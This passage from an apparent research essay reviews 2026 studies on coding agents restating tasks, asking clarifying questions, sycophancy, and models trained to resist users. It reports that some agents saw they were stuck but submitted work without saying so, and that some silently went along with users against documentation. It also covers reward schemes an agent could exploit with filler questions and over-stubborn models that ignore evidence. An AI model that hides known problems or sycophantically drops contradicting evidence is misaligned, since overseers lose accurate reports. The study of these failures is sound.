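In an invented example, 20 of 100 tasks have a serious problem. An agent that objects only when it sees fit might raise 12 of those problems and 4 false alarms, so 75% of its objections would be sound. If it had to object to every task, it might raise 18 of the problems, but only 18% of its objections would be sound and the rest would be filler. It would be better to let the agent report that it found no conflict, as long as it also lists where it looked, because the manager can check a statement such as "I read the logs for the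 last ten runs".

Questions can also test an agent's understanding in ways a form can't. In the benchmark *SWE-Clar* (2026), an agent first questions a simulated client, then answers questions about the client's requirements. A model grades these answers separately from the agent's code. The manager could similarly ask, "After your change, which jobs will still check for duplicates?" The agent couldn't answer by repeating the request, because the request doesn't contain the answer.

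### A second model that hasn't heard the diagnosis

Some developers already use a second model informally. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) gives tricky specifications to another model for review and says this often greatly improves the plan. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who build plans with several agents and treat disagreements between the agents as signs of gaps or weak assumptions. These reports are anecdotal, and a reviewer that reads the whole specification is also exposed to the developer's mistakes.

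The agent could instead write its restatement for somebody other than the manager, so that it has nobody to please. An experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, suggests this wouldn't help much. They gave four recent models multiple-choice factual questions together with a user's wrong answer. Some prompts told the model that the user would see its reply, and others that only an independent grader would. The user's answer influenced the models about as much either way. If restatements work like these questions, the second model shouldn't see the diagnosis at all.

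In the export case, the second model would get the logs, the repository and a shorter request: "The nightly export is too slow. Find out why and propose a fix." It would probably report that the network transfer takes most of the time, since nothing in the request suggests another cause. The manager would then see this report next to the first agent's restatement and notice that the two give different causes.

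This works for the diagnosis but not for the rest of the task. The second model wasn't given the instruction to remove the check, so it can't tell the manager whether it applied to one export or all of them. It might not mention finance either, because it has no reason to look into a check that takes four minutes. Somebody also has to remove the diagnosis from the request, and could easily remove a real constraint with it.

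The second model should write its own account before it sees the first model's. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which tested coding agents on chains of twenty related requests, found that agents could barely tell correct work from incorrect work when reviewing it. An outside message that something was wrong recovered part of the loss, but a fresh start without that message didn't. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes a comparison that would be useful for testing this with restatements. In one version, the second run receives the first answer and checks it. In the other, it starts from the same task without that answer. The paper notes that a first answer can focus a check but can also anchor it.

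Two models can still make the same mistake. Suppose each misses the network problem in 20 cases out of 100. If their errors are independent, the second model catches 16 of the first model's 20 misses. If the second also misses 60% of the cases the first misses, it catches only 8. Models trained on similar data may misread the same log, and models from different companies can both rely on an out-of-date note. However, if the first agent overlooked the network only because the manager blamed the check, even a second copy of the same model could help, because it wouldn't have been given the manager's theory.

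The choice of model could still make a large difference. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested how coding agents respond to users who insist on something that the repository's documentation contradicts. Each agent gave only six replies, but the results differed sharply. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along every time without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code and Kimi K3 never did so.

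*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) instead separated the search for missing information from the coding. Its system solved 69.4% of software bugs with incomplete descriptions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same approach with four models on another benchmark and found a smaller benefit. The approach scored an average F1 of 27.3% for asking the right questions, against 25.3% when the model decided for itself whether to ask. The two results are compatible, because Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and measured questions instead of solved tasks. Neither test hid a user's mistaken diagnosis from the second agent, and the benefit of doing so has not been measured.

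### Examples that the principal can reject

In 2022, Lahiri and colleagues proposed turning a request into small tests and asking the user whether each one matched what they wanted. TiCoder, a 2024 system that Fang and colleagues describe, uses such answers to formalize the user's intent and rank candidate programs. In the export case, the agent might ask:

> Two copies of the same invoice enter tonight's export. After the change, both go to the billing system. Is that what you want?

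A manager who had approved the short restatement might well say no. The agent wouldn't need to contradict anyone, or even to have read the note about finance. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the team behind the Qwen models, explains that an example can succeed where a summary fails because people often can't state everything they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out.

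An echoing agent could still choose an example that supports the manager's plan, such as one where the export completes without the check. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position*, a paper on making coding agents easier to work with, that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. Users then have to check whether the tests capture their intent. This is hard for models too. In the Qwen team's experiments, a model reached F1 scores above 90% when judging whether coding instructions were clear, but at most 81% when judging whether the tests matched the instructions.

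CONTRA, the method that Fang and colleagues developed, offers a better rule for choosing what to show the user. It picks questions rather than examples, but the same rule would work for both. For each possible question, the system takes two plausible answers, A and B, writes three programs for each answer, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. If at least two of the three programs for an answer give the same output, that output counts as stable. The system keeps the question only if

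o_A(x) ≠ o_B(x) for at least one input x,

where o_A(x) and o_B(x) are the stable outputs under the two answers. With "this export only" as one answer and "every job that shares the code" as the other, a duplicate record in some other job would produce different outputs. That record would also make a good example for the manager.

CONTRA had an average F1 of 41.2% across four models, nearly 14 points above the best alternative. About 45% of its questions matched ones that the benchmark's designers considered necessary. It was limited to five questions per task and asked only 38% of the necessary ones, leaving the user to find most of the gaps.

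CONTRA also discards any question whose answer is already in the request. The manager has said to remove the duplicate check, so they would never see the question "Should the duplicate check stay?" The method finds gaps in what the user said but doesn't check whether the user is mistaken.

The agent could also draft the change in a copy of the repository and have another model translate it back into words. For the export, the translation might read, "This removes the duplicate check from a module that several jobs use." The manager had mentioned only one job and would have a good chance of noticing the difference. Specine, another system that Fang and colleagues describe, similarly compares the original specification with one inferred from the generated code.

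The model that translates the change shouldn't see the request, or it may repeat the manager's words instead of reading the code. Back-translation also can't detect a bad idea that the code carries out faithfully. If the change skipped the check only in the nightly export, the translation would match the request, and finance would still have a problem.

### Training agents to ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know when to ask for help. In each of 300 software and database tasks, they hid several pieces of essential information or made them unclear, and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated colleague. With all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to find the gaps and ask about them, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models tested. On the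 software tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

An agent passed a task only if it resolved every gap, and most tasks had three to five, so these success rates understate how often agents asked useful questions. Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% in the software tasks.

Opus 4.6 also found fewer gaps in the database tasks when it couldn't explore the files. When it could read the task description but couldn't open the database or other files, it found only 11% of them. This is a good reason to ask for a restatement after the agent has explored the files, when the restatement is closer to a back-brief than to a confirmation brief. Detection dropped least for contradictions, probably because they often appear in the request itself.

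A model sorted the failures by type, and in 45% of Opus 4.6's "alignment" failures the agent had recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. This resembles the customer-service agents that recognised a problem but didn't tell the customer.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for a question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received a further reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more of the tasks it hadn't trained on. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned something more general than a list of database questions.

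The reward favours asking questions. If p is the chance that a question concerns a real gap, asking raises the expected reward whenever 0.3p exceeds 0.1(1 − p), that is, whenever p is above 25%. The final reward lowers that threshold further. The model can ask about three wasted questions for every useful one without losing reward. That may be fine with a simulated colleague, but it would annoy most managers.

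Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, built a benchmark in which simulated users have limited patience. Each question uses some of it, and a rejected proposal uses more. When too little is left for another question, the agent has to proceed with what it knows. A question can also make a user reconsider what they want, so a restatement may change the task as well as check it. More capable interaction consistently helped, but agents still performed far worse than they could with perfect information about the user's intent.

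Most of this research teaches agents to fill gaps in their information. For example, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, but the manager's goal was already clear. In HiL-Bench, the simulated colleague answers only questions about gaps that the researchers registered and treats all others as irrelevant. An agent that raised the note about finance would lose 0.1 points unless the researchers had registered the note as a gap.

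*Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2026) comes closer to the export case by training models to choose between asking a question, agreeing with the user and contradicting them. The training penalises the model for each question, for contradicting a user who hasn't tried to influence it, and for agreeing with a misleading opinion. It reduced sycophancy in 11 languages without hurting performance. However, this method requires knowing when a user is applying pressure and which answer they favour. To train agents this way on real tasks, a developer would first have to find out which managers were wrong.

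### Voicing a concern and then complying

Developers also write down how their models should disagree. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to flag a course of action that seems mistaken and then respect the principal's decision. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models to push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests, while respecting the user's final decision.

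The candid restatement in the export case follows both norms. An agent that wrote the short one couldn't justify leaving out the warning as respect for the manager's decision. A manager who approved the short version didn't know that finance had a stake in the matter, so they never decided to overrule finance.

These norms describe good behaviour but don't guarantee it. They also have the gap on omissions that Ye and colleagues noted, though a rule about flagging mistakes could easily close it by requiring the agent to report any evidence it found against the request.

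### When a model becomes too stubborn

Training a model to resist users can make it resist evidence too. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured two kinds of changed answer separately. A model can abandon a correct answer because the user objects without evidence, or correct a wrong answer after seeing a relevant note. They then trained four small open models to keep correct answers under pressure.

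In one case, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking dataset, but it also corrected its own mistakes 49 to 54 points less often when shown evidence. Three of the four models had some trade-off of this kind on three of the four datasets. The fourth, Qwen3 8B, became no more resistant to pressure on any of them. Training on both goals at once reduced the trade-off in the two Llama models and Gemma but did not eliminate it.

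The trade-off isn't inevitable. On questions about little-known people and things, the same training made Llama 3.1 give in 42 points less often and correct itself about 10 points more often. These models are much smaller than the ones that run most agents.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. They recorded how often a model changed its answer to one suggested by a user or by a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the source's 27%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

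Half of the suggestions were correct, so neither model did very well. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the trustworthy source's wrong suggestions, while Opus 5 could have accepted at most 54% of the correct ones. A model's resistance to users is therefore a poor measure of its judgement unless the test also includes suggestions it should accept.

Prompts against sycophancy had the same side effect. They mentioned only the user, but they also made models less willing to accept answers from reliable sources. In the export case, an agent with such a prompt might stand by its diagnosis when the manager blames the duplicate check, and then dismiss the manager's explanation that the timer in the logs has been broken since Tuesday. Ma and colleagues' models already had this weakness before any training to resist pressure. Llama 3.1 corrected 61% of its wrong answers when it saw a reference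 note, but only 54% when the same note was presented as the user's own opinion.

In XYEval and CAVE-BENCH, the user is always wrong. A test of candid restatements should also include some tasks on which the manager's diagnosis is correct, and count how often the agent still disputes it.
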